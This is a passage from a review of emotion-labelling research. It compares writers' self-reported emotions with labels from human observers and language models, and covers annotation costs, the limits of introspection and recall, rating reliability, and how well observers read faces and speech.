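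Five observers each labelled 500 of the stories. They saw only the story, but answered the same questions about how the writer must have seen the event. Their macro F1 against the writers' labels was 0.47 for positive emotions and 0.45 for negative ones. Li and colleagues' observers scored well below this on a similar measure with a long list of emotions. However, the two studies used different lists, and Sun and colleagues scored positive and negative emotions separately.

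The observers ticked fewer emotions than the writers did. Where there were any positive emotions, observers ticked 3.4 on average and writers 4.1. Observers also rated negative feelings as slightly weaker. They ticked a few emotions more often than the writers did, including loneliness, panic, guilt and confusion. Perhaps observers imagined how they would have felt in the writer's place, but the study did not test this.

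### What the labels cost

Researchers often choose observers because each label is cheaper, but they rarely rely on one observer, and several can cost more than the writer. Sun and colleagues paid £4.20 for each story that a writer wrote and labelled, and £1.68 for each observer's label, including the recruitment platform's fees. Five observers cost £8.40 per story, twice as much as the writer. In total, the team spent about £4,200 on 1,000 writers and the same amount on observers for half of the stories.

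Li and colleagues paid more per post for observers' labels than for authors' own. They gave each author $2.50 for uploading and labelling at least five posts, or about 42 cents for each post they kept. Each observer received $2.00 for labelling five to ten posts, or 20 to 40 cents a post. Each post needed six observers, so their labels cost $1.20 to $2.40 a post in total.

These figures apply only when researchers can recruit the people who produce the material, and they don't include the work of checking submissions. Li and colleagues inspected screenshots of account pages to make sure authors were submitting their own posts.

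### Language models as annotators

Language models cost far less than either kind of human labeller, and many teams now use them to label emotion. Their labels are observer labels, since they are based on the text, not on having had the feeling. The question is whether they match writers' self-reports more closely than human observers' labels do.

In Li and colleagues' study, language models matched the writers' self-reported emotions better than human observers did. Five models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same screenshots and nearly the same instructions as the observers. The models' majority vote scored a macro F1 of 0.40 against the self-reports, compared with 0.32 for observers similar to the writers and 0.28 for dissimilar ones. With the emotion categories merged into seven, the scores were 0.54, 0.47 and 0.45.

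The models scored higher because they assigned more labels. In the table, precision is the share of a rater's labels that match the author's, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the rater also assigned.

| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Observers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

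The models found half of the emotions that authors had ticked, and were wrong no more often than the human observers. But they labelled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors and about 4% for the observers. A dataset labelled this way would teach a model that nearly everything people write expresses some emotion.

Li and colleagues also told the models the author's age group, gender and race. This changed F1 by a statistically significant amount but made almost no practical difference, as the median stayed at 0.40. People, by contrast, did slightly better when they shared these traits with the author.

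Sun and colleagues compared the answers of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the 1,000 writers' own. On negative emotions, these two models came closer to the writers than an average human observer did, with macro F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.51 against 0.45. They also came closer on how strong the feelings were and on the 22 ratings of how the writer had seen the event. On positive emotions, the models had a slightly higher macro F1, but when Sun and colleagues scored each story separately and averaged the results, human observers scored 0.62, against 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration.

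The comparison may have favored the models in two ways. The human score averages individual observers' results, and a vote among five observers might have scored higher, although voting barely helped the readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study. GPT-4o also assembled the stories and, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, may have added details. Text tidied up by one language model could be easier for another to interpret.

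Sun and colleagues also used the models to test whether observers lack information that the writer has. They gave each model the writer's explanation of how they had seen the event, such as whether they had felt in control of it. The models' predictions of the writer's 22 ratings improved significantly. Their choice of emotion words improved by some measures, but not when the researchers scored story by story. When the models used explanations they had written themselves, most became worse at predicting the ratings and the strength of the feelings. They tended to exaggerate the writer's emotions in these explanations and then rely on those descriptions. The improvement with the writer's explanations supports the idea that part of the gap comes from knowledge only the writer has, though it is indirect evidence about human observers.

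In a dataset of perceived emotion such as BRIGHTER, a model would need to imitate human observers, including how much they differ from one another, so coming closer to the writer's own ratings is no advantage. Sun and colleagues asked four smaller open models to rate the same stories repeatedly, sometimes posing as people with particular backgrounds and personalities. Ranking the 22 ratings by how much the models varied gave a very different order from ranking them by how much human observers disagreed. The best match between the two rankings was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

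### The studies side by side

The measures in this table are not interchangeable, so an F1 of 0.32 over 28 emotions cannot be ranked against a correlation of 0.41 over one scale. The figures also depend on the number of categories, the length of the material and how researchers combined the observers' labels. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Material | What the self-label recorded | Agreement |
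|---|---|---|---|
| Busso and Narayanan | Improvised scenes by six actors | The actor's emotion in each turn, on watching the video; treated as the intended emotion | Kappa among listeners falls from 0.34 to 0.32 when the actor joins; on ratings, the actor is about as close as another listener |
| Truong and colleagues | Speech of 28 people playing a video game | Felt emotion every 10 seconds, on watching the video and the game | Correlation of 0.33 for arousal and 0.41 for valence |
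| Park and colleagues | Debates between 32 students | Felt emotion every 5 seconds, on watching the video | Low alphas; for arousal, five strangers' vote closer than the opponent for 22 of 32 students |
| Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues | 2,640 posts on Vent | The writer's feeling when posting | F1 of 0.15 over 88 emotions and 0.38 over 9 categories |
| Troiano and colleagues | 1,200 short descriptions of events | The emotion the event had caused, from memory | On appraisals, readers closer to one another than to the writer |
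| Li and colleagues | 729 social media posts | The emotions the post expressed | Macro F1 of 0.32 for similar observers, 0.28 for dissimilar ones and 0.40 for language models |
| *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* | 179 role-played customer service chats | The customer's emotions in their own messages, after 11 more chats | Alpha of 0.21 with annotators, against 0.61 among annotators |
| Sun and colleagues | 500 stories about real events | The emotions the event had caused, from memory | Macro F1 of 0.47 for positive emotions and 0.45 for negative ones |

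## How accurately people report their own feelings

A nurse who was tense during a shift might tick "calm" on a form afterward because she never noticed the tension, because she has forgotten it, or because she doesn't want her employer to know. Critics of self-report often treat these as one problem, but a remedy for one may not help with the others. Asking her during the shift would help if she had forgotten, and an anonymous form would help if she was hiding the tension from her employer, but neither would help if she never noticed it.

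### Whether people know what they feel

The best-known evidence against introspection is mostly about whether people know the causes of their behaviour, rather than whether they know their feelings. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it. They did not extend this to feelings, and accepted that people know more about their own emotions than observers do.

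Their findings do apply when researchers ask for causes as well as feelings. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a phone app for logging emotions that included the optional question "What do you think sparked this emotion?" A user may report the emotion correctly but only make a sensible guess at its cause.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, doubts that people know even their current experience. He asks readers to examine an emotion they are having and say whether it is entirely bodily, where it is located, and whether joy always feels the same. He suspects most people find this much harder than saying how many wheels a car has. But somebody filling in a valence scale doesn't need to answer such questions, because a person can be unsure whether her dread is in her chest or her thoughts and still be sure that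 it is unpleasant.

In another, more damaging example, his wife says he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and can't find it, but he concludes that he is wrong because she reads his face better than he introspects. If that is right, her label would be better than his even for felt emotion. But his only evidence for her reading is her track record in such disputes, and he may have looked irritated without feeling it.

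It is also hard to show that self-reports are accurate. Skidelsky (2014) thinks people are probably reliable judges of their own happiness, but points out that nobody can claim this without some other measure of how happy they are.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* that moods in particular can colour a person's experience without the person being able to notice them. He compares this to a refrigerator's whine, which people stop hearing until it cuts out. Jäger (2009), in *Affective Ignorance*, supports the idea with an experiment in which people worked for three hours in a simulated office, either in quiet or with low-intensity noise. Those who worked with noise showed more bodily and behavioural signs of stress, but the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they felt worried, frustrated or tense.

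Jäger infers that the workers exposed to noise misjudged their own state. But their bodies may have been under strain without their feeling it, in which case their reports of felt emotion were correct. The physical evidence was also mixed, since the noise raised the workers' adrenaline but not their cortisol.

Jäger's evidence on "repressors" is stronger. Researchers selected people who scored low on an anxiety questionnaire but high on a scale of social desirability, which has items such as never hesitating to help someone in trouble. They then exposed them to stressors such as footage of industrial accidents. The repressors reacted at least as strongly in body and behaviour as the comparison groups, yet reported little or no distress. Jäger adds that truly anxious people with similar reactions did call themselves anxious, so anyone who denies that the repressors were anxious has to explain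 the difference. Barrett could reply that the two groups interpreted similar bodily signals differently.

Sometimes people have no feeling to report. Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012) examined many randomly selected moments in people's experience and found that feelings were often absent or too faint to observe. A form that lists only emotions makes people in such moments invent one. Jäger argues that anyone who trusts the report "I'm sad" should also trust "I can't tell", which suggests letting people give that answer. Some users of Singh and colleagues' app asked for "neutral", "blank" and "confused" as choices. The app also let users rate their confidence in each report, which some found reassuring and others burdensome.

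### People who struggle to name their emotions

Some people find it much harder than others to identify or describe their feelings, a trait psychologists call alexithymia. The usual test, the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, includes statements such as "I often don't know why I am angry", and researchers class people who score 61 or more out of 100 as alexithymic. In the meta-analysis *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, 25 of 508 non-autistic people (4.9%) reached that score, compared with 204 of 497 autistic people (41.0%). A second meta-analysis, *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, has almost the same figure for non-autistic people and about 50% for autistic people. A dataset builder who relies on self-reports should therefore expect less accurate labels from some groups than from others.

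A questionnaire is an odd way to measure alexithymia, since people who know little about their feelings may not realise it. Jäger describes a study of 380 people that also used tasks with right answers. Participants matched stories, photographs of faces and photographs of scenes to emotions, sometimes without using any words. Those with higher alexithymia scores did worse on both the verbal and the non-verbal tasks, so a small vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. But the tasks tested how well people recognise emotions in stories and pictures, which is only indirect evidence of how well they know their own. The results also suggest that people with alexithymia would be poor observers of other people's emotions.

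Emotional granularity, a related trait, is how finely a person distinguishes between emotions. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* gives the example of someone who feels angry after missing a promotion, afraid after bad news about their health and sad after negative feedback. A less granular person might report similar amounts of all three emotions each time. Researchers measure granularity by asking people to rate several emotions on many occasions. *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* describes the usual calculation, which is based on how closely a person's ratings of different negative emotions rise and fall together. If someone rates anger, fear and sadness all 4 on Monday, 1 on Tuesday and 3 on Wednesday, their granularity is as low as it can be.

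Ratings from a person with low emotional granularity can show that Monday was worse than Tuesday but not whether Monday's feeling was anger or fear. Such a person may rate valence accurately but choose an inaccurate word from a long list of emotions. Low granularity doesn't prove that people misreport their feelings, because those feelings may really be less distinct. They may also be clearly aware of a feeling but lack a category for it. De Vlieger and Giustina, in *Introspection of Emotions*, argue that the most basic stage of introspecting an emotion doesn't involve classifying it.

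People seem to distinguish their emotions more finely with practice. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021), in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, found that granularity rose among people who reported their emotions repeatedly in daily life. This is encouraging for researchers who want to train participants, though finer distinctions are not necessarily more correct. It also means a person's labels from the first and last days of a study may not be comparable.

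### Whether they remember it

Doubting people's memory of their feelings is different from doubting their introspection. In *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, Skidelsky notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman thinks people can be wrong about how happy they were over a period, but only because they may misremember the moments within it.

The psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore explained such mistakes in 2002 with their accessibility model, in which people answer from the most specific information still available to them. Someone asked how they feel now can consult the feeling itself. A few hours later the feeling has gone, so they recall details of what happened and work out how they must have felt. When the details fade or the period is too long to go through, they rely on general beliefs about situations ("birthdays are fun") or about themselves ("I'm an anxious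 person").

Robinson and Clore found evidence in response times that people report their feelings over short periods from memory and over longer periods from general beliefs. People took longer to answer as the period they were asked about grew from moments to days and weeks, which suggests they were searching through more memories. For periods longer than that, answers stopped slowing down, which suggests people were consulting a belief instead. This model also explains a 1998 finding by Barrett and colleagues. Women described themselves as more emotional than men did on general questionnaires, but the difference disappeared when the same people reported their emotions soon after social interactions. The questionnaires had probably picked up stereotypes.

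Even a recent, vivid memory can be selective. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation, known as the peak-end rule, is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

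A single recalled label can misrepresent a ten-minute recording. If a student was bored for nine minutes and laughed at the end, she may label the whole conversation "amused", and a model trained on that label would learn to associate nine minutes of bored speech with amusement. Asking about short segments, as Park and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

Recall is much more accurate for comparing people than for comparing moments. In *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, participants reported their emotions repeatedly for a week and then rated the whole week from memory. Across participants, the recalled ratings correlated 0.85 with the average of the momentary reports for negative emotions and 0.91 for positive ones.

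A correlation this high doesn't rule out a consistent error, because it would be the same if everyone remembered the week as one point worse than it was. It also doesn't measure whether someone could recall how they felt at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, which a researcher needs to label Tuesday's heart signal. The participants had also just spent a week recording their emotions, which may have made the week easier to remember.

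The obvious remedy is to ask people how they feel at the time, but frequent prompts tire them, as Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) warn in *AnnoSense*, a set of guidelines for collecting emotion data in daily life. People also ignore some prompts, and their mood may affect which ones. If it does, the reports collected over a week misrepresent that week, even though each is accurate about its own moment.

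### Whether they say it

People who know and remember what they felt may still report something else. The usual concern is that they will give socially desirable answers, especially if an employer, a teacher or the other person in the recording might see them. Researchers concluded that the repressors who claimed to meet impossibly high standards mostly believed it, so questionnaires can't easily separate socially desirable answers from self-deception.

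Privacy may reduce deliberate concealment. One participant in the 2026 app study, who mostly logged sadness, depression and anxiety, was willing to name the emotion but worried about anyone learning the reasons for it. People like this may answer a short form more honestly than a diary, though the form gives researchers less detail.

People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they are asked. Patrick Shrout and colleagues tested this in 2018 by randomly assigning people to start reporting on different dates. On a given day, some were answering for the first time and others had answered before, so real events could not explain a difference. The first-time reports were higher, especially for negative feelings and physical symptoms. The comparison alone can't show whether people exaggerate at first or become careless later.

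Initial elevation doesn't appear in every study. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* (2024) describes differences between the first day of a diary study and a day one week later, in both the average answers and how much they varied. But *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* (2025) found no initial elevation in either of two kinds of rating scale, one with numbered steps and one with a continuous line. Dataset builders can easily guard against the effect by treating the first few reports as practice, but not if they collect only one self-report per person.

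Asking people repeatedly how they feel may change the feeling as well as the report. Kassam and Mendes found that angry people's bodies responded differently when they had to report their feelings. One user of the logging app said its notifications made her realise she was in a bad or good mood she hadn't noticed. This probably made her label more accurate, but noticing a mood may also change it.

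Other errors come from the form itself. Larradet, Niewiadomski and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild*, cite a field study by Jennifer Healey and colleagues of people who were free to move around. The participants marked their feelings on a map with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical axis, and took the origin to mean zero arousal. The origin actually represents a medium level, with calm and sleepy states below it. Someone who thinks arousal can't go below the origin has to mark sleepiness next to ordinary alertness. A model trained on these labels would learn to treat the two as the same.

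Picture scales avoid some of this confusion because people choose the figure that looks like how they feel. The best known is the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of cartoon figures like those that IEMOCAP's raters used. In 1994, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang, who designed the manikin, compared it with a questionnaire that needed 18 separate ratings. The two matched closely for pleasure and arousal, the most common scales, but less well for dominance. So a few pictures can replace a long questionnaire for pleasure and arousal, although the match doesn't show that either form is accurate.

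Training is the other remedy. Singh and colleagues began with a tutorial on valence and arousal, and 78.8% of their participants found it helpful. Nobody tested whether it reduced mistakes. An easy test would be to have people place words such as "sleepy" and "furious" on the valence-arousal map before and after the tutorial. Training can't remove every difference in how people use a scale, and some differences follow language and culture.

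### How noisy a single rating is

Even honest people who understand a form will not answer it exactly the same way twice. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* notes that researchers who collect momentary reports seldom say how reliable they are. Reported reliability depends heavily on what the reports are used for. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, reliability was 0.99 for telling students apart by their typical mood. For telling one moment in a student's life from another, it was 0.48 for positive feelings and 0.59 for negative ones. Averaging many reports cancels most of the noise in an estimate of a student's typical mood, but a dataset that labels individual moments can't use such an average.

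These figures describe scores that combine several questions. Many datasets ask just one question per feeling, and the reliability of a single question is harder to find. It can be estimated. If k questions that measure the same thing equally well have a combined reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one of them:

reliability of one question = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

In *Moment-to-moment affective dynamics in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, people answered three questions about positive feelings (happy, relaxed, contented) and three about negative ones (irritated, low, nervous) up to ten times a day for six days. The table shows the formula applied to the paper's reported reliabilities.

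| Group | Three positive questions | One positive question (estimate) | Three negative questions | One negative question (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Healthy comparison group | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

By these estimates, between a third and two-thirds of the variation in a person's answers to one question reflects real changes in feeling. The estimates are probably too low for the exact feeling each question names, because someone can be relaxed without being happy, and the formula counts that real difference as noise. Asking the same question twice within a minute or two would be a more direct test, though people may repeat their first answer.

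Noise of this kind lowers every correlation that involves the ratings, an effect known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(rel<sub>1</sub> × rel<sub>2</sub>)

Here rel<sub>1</sub> and rel<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose what people felt correlates 0.60 with what observers generally perceive. If the self-reports have a reliability of 0.6 and the observers' averaged ratings 0.8, a researcher will see a correlation of 0.60 × √0.48, or about 0.42.

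The formula can also estimate the true correlation from an observed one. Truong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between gamers' and observers' ratings of valence. With the same reliabilities, the true correlation would be about 0.59. If the gamers' reliability was only 0.4, it would be 0.72. Noise could therefore account for a good part of the gap between self-reports and observers, but estimating how much requires measuring the reliabilities in the same study. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. It doesn't correct for consistent errors, such as a repressor reporting no distress every time, because these don't lower reliability.

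Comparing each person with themselves removes some consistent errors. Park and colleagues did a version of this by subtracting each rater's most common score, so that a habit of choosing high numbers would not count as disagreement. But this also removes any real differences between people. Only differences between moments remain, and the university students' momentary ratings measured these much less reliably than differences between people. Subtraction also doesn't help if the error changes with the situation. According to Jäger, repressors report more emotion than other people when nothing threatens their self-esteem and much less when something does.

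Comparisons within a person are the fairest way to check self-reports against the body, since resting heart rates differ so much between people. In 2005, Iris Mauss and colleagues measured people's feelings, facial behaviour and bodily responses second by second during a film that made them amused and then sad. Feelings and facial behaviour were closely associated, but bodily responses were only modestly associated with either. The link with facial behaviour is some independent evidence that people were reporting something real. The modest link with the body is harder to interpret, because heart rate is noisy and responds to much besides emotion, but it does limit how well any program could predict self-reports from bodily signals alone.

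### Letting people choose how and when to report

Singh and colleagues tested a different remedy by letting people pick the format and the time. Their 33 participants, aged 20 to 37, used an app for a planned seven days. Each chose four daily reminder times and could also log an emotion whenever they liked. The quick format took about a minute and asked for a quadrant of the valence–arousal map and any number of emotion words. A longer format added four diary questions, and a third replaced the questions with a chatbot conversation.

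The participants answered only 146 of 884 scheduled reminders (16.5%), although they had chosen the times themselves. They made another 359 entries unprompted. They were unpaid, and the study overlapped with a festival season, so a paid study would probably get more answers, but the result is still evidence against using fixed schedules.

Scheduled entries were also more often positive than unprompted ones (about 73% versus 62%, a statistically significant difference). When people are upset, they may turn to an app on their own or ignore its reminders. Either way, the two methods sample different moments, so a researcher who wants to know how people usually feel can't simply pool the entries.

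Giving people a choice of format made less difference. They used the quick format for 433 of the 505 entries, the diary for 52 and the chatbot for 20, though a technical fault lost some chatbot data. Valence, arousal and the number of emotion words did not differ significantly between formats. This is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, because there were few long entries and people chose a format to suit the moment, with some saying they saved the diary for stronger or more confusing feelings. Participants with higher alexithymia scores were less likely to use the quick format, perhaps because writing helped them work out what they felt.

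The longer entries added information that the labels lacked. "Sleepy" meant exhaustion after an overnight train journey in one entry and low motivation at work in another. A participant who chose only "Depressed" described a fight with her husband, puffy eyes and a sense that he would not try to understand her. Another chose "Hopeful" but described herself as "excited stressed". The labels weren't wrong, but a model trained on them alone would treat the two sleepy people as in the same state and miss the hopeful participant's stress.

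Singh and colleagues studied how people used the formats, not whether the reports were accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would have to assign the formats at random and compare the reports with a separate measure, such as the person's behaviour in the next hour.

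## How accurately observers read other people's feelings

Researchers usually score observers against the observed person's own report because they have nothing better. Some of the observers' apparent mistakes will therefore be mistakes in the report. If a repressor reports no distress and an observer sees distress, researchers will count the observer as wrong even if she was right.

### What faces show

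*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found only weak evidence for the common assumption that people make a particular face for each emotion, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. The review covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies that it drew on, people showed the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and the correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.31. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found that emotions and complete expressions occurred together at an average rate of 0.13, which rose to 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

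In one experiment on surprise, people left a laboratory expecting a corridor and instead walked into an unfamiliar room. Only 5% showed the complete expression of raised eyebrows, wide eyes and open mouth, and another 17% showed part of it, according to *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020). The participants thought they had looked more surprised than they had. Facial expressions also depend on company. Bowlers who had just made a strike seldom smiled while facing the pins but often smiled when they turned to their friends.

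A scowl could still be good evidence of anger if people rarely scowled for other reasons. If a person is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 22 of the angry moments and 5% of the rest, perhaps when concentrating, then she scowls 22 times when angry and 45 times when not. An observer who took every scowl for anger would be right about a third of the scowls and would miss 78 of the 100 angry moments. The 5% is hypothetical because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion.

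*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, uses their own numbers to argue the opposite. The association is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. The two sides disagree mostly about what the correlation should be useful for. A correlation of 0.30 is decent evidence that feelings affect faces. But if feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, someone using the expression to guess whether a feeling was stronger than average would be right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

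Noise in self-reports also lowers the correlation. If the reports had a reliability of 0.5 and the measurements of the face 0.8, a measured correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.47.

Other critics think researchers have been looking for the wrong expressions. *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside the review by Barrett and colleagues, proposes a much longer list of emotions than the usual six. It also proposes measuring the voice, body and head movements, which might help detect a smile of embarrassment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

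Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, compared facial expressions with reported feelings in 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos. Viewers reported their feelings using a list of 34 emotions, while other people and a neural network rated their faces. Averaged over enough American viewers, facial expressions predicted the average reported feeling for a video at 0.70, while a single American viewer's expression predicted it at only 0.26.

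The higher figure applies to videos, meaning that a researcher could work out which clip disgusts people by watching a crowd, whereas a dataset label usually describes one person on one occasion. Another of the study's analyses found that people's own faces predicted their reports much better than other viewers' faces did, which is more encouraging about individuals. However, the researchers had told participants to react in a way that would let others understand their feelings, after people in a pilot admitted holding back. Several of the researchers also work for Hume AI, which sells emotion-reading software.

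Observers do badly at judging what people feel from recordings of spontaneous reactions. Tcherkassof and Dupré tested 1,383 people and Affdex, a commercial program that classifies expressions, on 232 videos of such reactions. Both the observers and Affdex had low accuracy when their answers were compared with what the people in the videos said they had felt.

Outside the laboratory, observers usually have more information than a face alone provides. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, viewers judged the same photographs differently when they also read the scenario the actor was playing.

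### Following a person moment by moment

Empathic accuracy is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what another person is thinking and feeling. William Ickes and colleagues published the original method for measuring it in 1990. They left two strangers alone in a room and secretly filmed them. Each stranger then watched the video, stopped it wherever they remembered having a particular thought or feeling, and wrote it down. Each also watched the video with pauses where the other had stopped it, and wrote a guess at what the other had been thinking or feeling. Judges scored each guess by how closely it matched what the other person had reported.

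In studies that ask people to guess what someone else was thinking and feeling, strangers typically earn about 20% of the available points, and close friends and spouses earn 30% to 35%. The test is hard because the guesses have to match specific thoughts ("I wonder if she noticed my shirt") as well as feelings.

Jamil Zaki, Niall Bolger and Kevin Ochsner devised an easier test in 2008. They filmed people describing emotional events from their own lives. Each speaker then watched the video and continuously rated how positive or negative they had felt while talking. Viewers rated the speaker's feelings in the same way, and the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings over time. The average correlation was a little under 0.5. Viewers who considered themselves empathic were more accurate than others only when the speaker was expressive, so an observer's accuracy depends partly on the person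 being observed. In a follow-up, they found that accuracy depended most on what viewers could hear, especially the words.

These correlations don't reflect a viewer's habit of rating everything too high or too low. The speakers also picked emotional stories, which have bigger swings in feeling than ordinary conversation and are easier to follow.

Zaki later helped to make a dataset with the same method. In *Modeling emotion in complex stories*, Ong, Wu and colleagues (2019) selected 193 clips from 49 speakers, with an average length of just over two minutes. They recruited 700 observers online, and about 20 rated each clip by moving a slider. On the clips reserved for testing, a single observer's ratings agreed only moderately with the weighted average of the others' (a concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, of 0.50), even though all the observers had the same evidence.

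The speakers had also rated their own clips, but Ong and colleagues trained and tested their models only on the observers' ratings. They reasoned that speakers know how the story will end and can feel their own bodies, and that a computer has neither kind of information.

Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, scored each clip's transcript with six measures based on lists of positive and negative words, then correlated the scores with the clip's average ratings. The correlations were 0.51 to 0.64 with the speakers' own ratings and 0.55 to 0.73 with the observers'. By the logic of the method of triads, the observers' higher correlations would suggest that their ratings were closer to the truth. But the observers had heard the words, and if they relied on them too heavily, they would make the same errors as the word-based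 measures, such as misjudging a speaker who tells a sad story fondly.

In 3,311 transcripts of roughly half-hour conversations between strangers, the same word measures had no consistent relation to how people reported feeling. Small talk contains fewer feelings to detect, and people may have inaccurately summed up how they felt over the half hour. Either way, results from emotional monologues are a poor guide to how well anyone could label feelings in ordinary conversation.

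Feelings are even harder to read in interviews, perhaps because people are trying to make a good impression. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, filmed 55 people aged 18 to 23 answering six work-related questions. After each answer, the interviewees chose one of five combinations of valence and arousal to describe how they had felt. Four observers rated the recordings on the same scales. Averaged over the interview, the interviewees' and observers' ratings correlated 0.32 for valence and 0.18 for arousal, and the arousal correlation could easily be due to chance. The reliability of the observers' ratings ranged from about 0.6 on some questions to zero on others. On a second set of more personal questions, the observers were so inconsistent that Zhang and Chang declined to interpret the results.

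### What training changes

The psychologists Arthur Graesser and Sidney D'Mello compared several kinds of observer in a study of 28 students learning about computers from AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. Each student used it for about half an hour while cameras recorded their face and screen. Each student then watched their recording and labelled their own state every 20 seconds as boredom, confusion, delight, flow, frustration, surprise or neutral. Another student labelled the same recording, as did two judges the researchers had trained to code facial movements and follow the tutoring dialogue.

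| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Learner and fellow student | 0.08 |
| Learner and each trained judge | 0.14 and 0.16 |
| Fellow student and each trained judge | 0.14 and 0.18 |
| The two trained judges | 0.36 |

Training roughly doubled agreement with the learner, but agreement remained very low. The judges agreed far more with each other than with the learner. When D'Mello and colleagues used experienced schoolteachers as observers, the teachers did about as poorly as the untrained students.

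In a study published in 2016, D'Mello tested whether practice and discussion bring observers' labels closer to those of the people they are judging. In each of nine rounds, pairs of observers labelled new video and then discussed their differences. Agreement within the pairs was 64% higher in the last round than in the first, and most of the gain came in the first three rounds. But the observers' agreement with the people in the videos, who had already labelled themselves, did not noticeably improve.

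D'Mello's results point to a problem with how dataset builders train raters. The MSP-Podcast team gave its student raters weekly reports on how closely they agreed with one another. Based on those results, this feedback should make the labels more consistent but no closer to what the speakers felt.

Feedback based on the observed person's own reports may work better. In a 1995 study, Carol Marangoni, Ickes and colleagues had 80 people watch recorded therapy sessions and guess what the client was thinking and feeling at various points. Those who were told after each guess what the client had reported improved faster. A dataset builder could do the same by collecting self-reports for only a few hundred clips and training every rater on them. This would not help with feelings that show no outward sign, but it might teach raters which signs they overlook.

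### Errors that more raters do not remove

Adding raters cannot recover a feeling that someone has hidden from everyone. In a study by Klaus Scherer and Grazia Ceschi, which Tcherkassof and Dupré describe, passengers at an airport baggage office reported anger or sadness about their lost luggage but showed very few negative expressions. The agents dealt with such passengers for a living, yet their impressions of what the passengers felt had very little connection with the passengers' own ratings.

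Shared stereotypes are worse, because voting makes the errors they cause more likely. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of mistaking a certain child's puzzled face for an angry one. The majority will be wrong 65% of the time with three raters, 68% with five, and about 85% with 25, yet the label will look more trustworthy as raters are added.

In a 2020 study, Amy Halberstadt and colleagues showed 178 trainee teachers 72 short clips of Black and white child actors, each displaying one of six emotions. The trainees mistook the expressions of Black boys and girls for anger more often than those of white children. Because the children were acting, the researchers knew which emotion each face was meant to show without relying on self-reports. The errors were therefore misreadings of expressed emotion, so this bias matters even for datasets whose labels are meant to describe only what people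 express.

One impression can also influence another. Zhang and Chang's observers judged interviewees who seemed to be in a pleasant state to be more competent, with a correlation of 0.70. Some of that correlation may reflect a real link, but the same four people made both judgements from the same videos.

Observers also misread autistic people, though the evidence is more mixed than for race. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues (2016) filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke, and asked non-autistic viewers which event it had been. The viewers were less accurate for the autistic people. But in a separate test, viewers rated the autistic people as equally expressive for three of the four events, which suggests their reactions were visible but unfamiliar.

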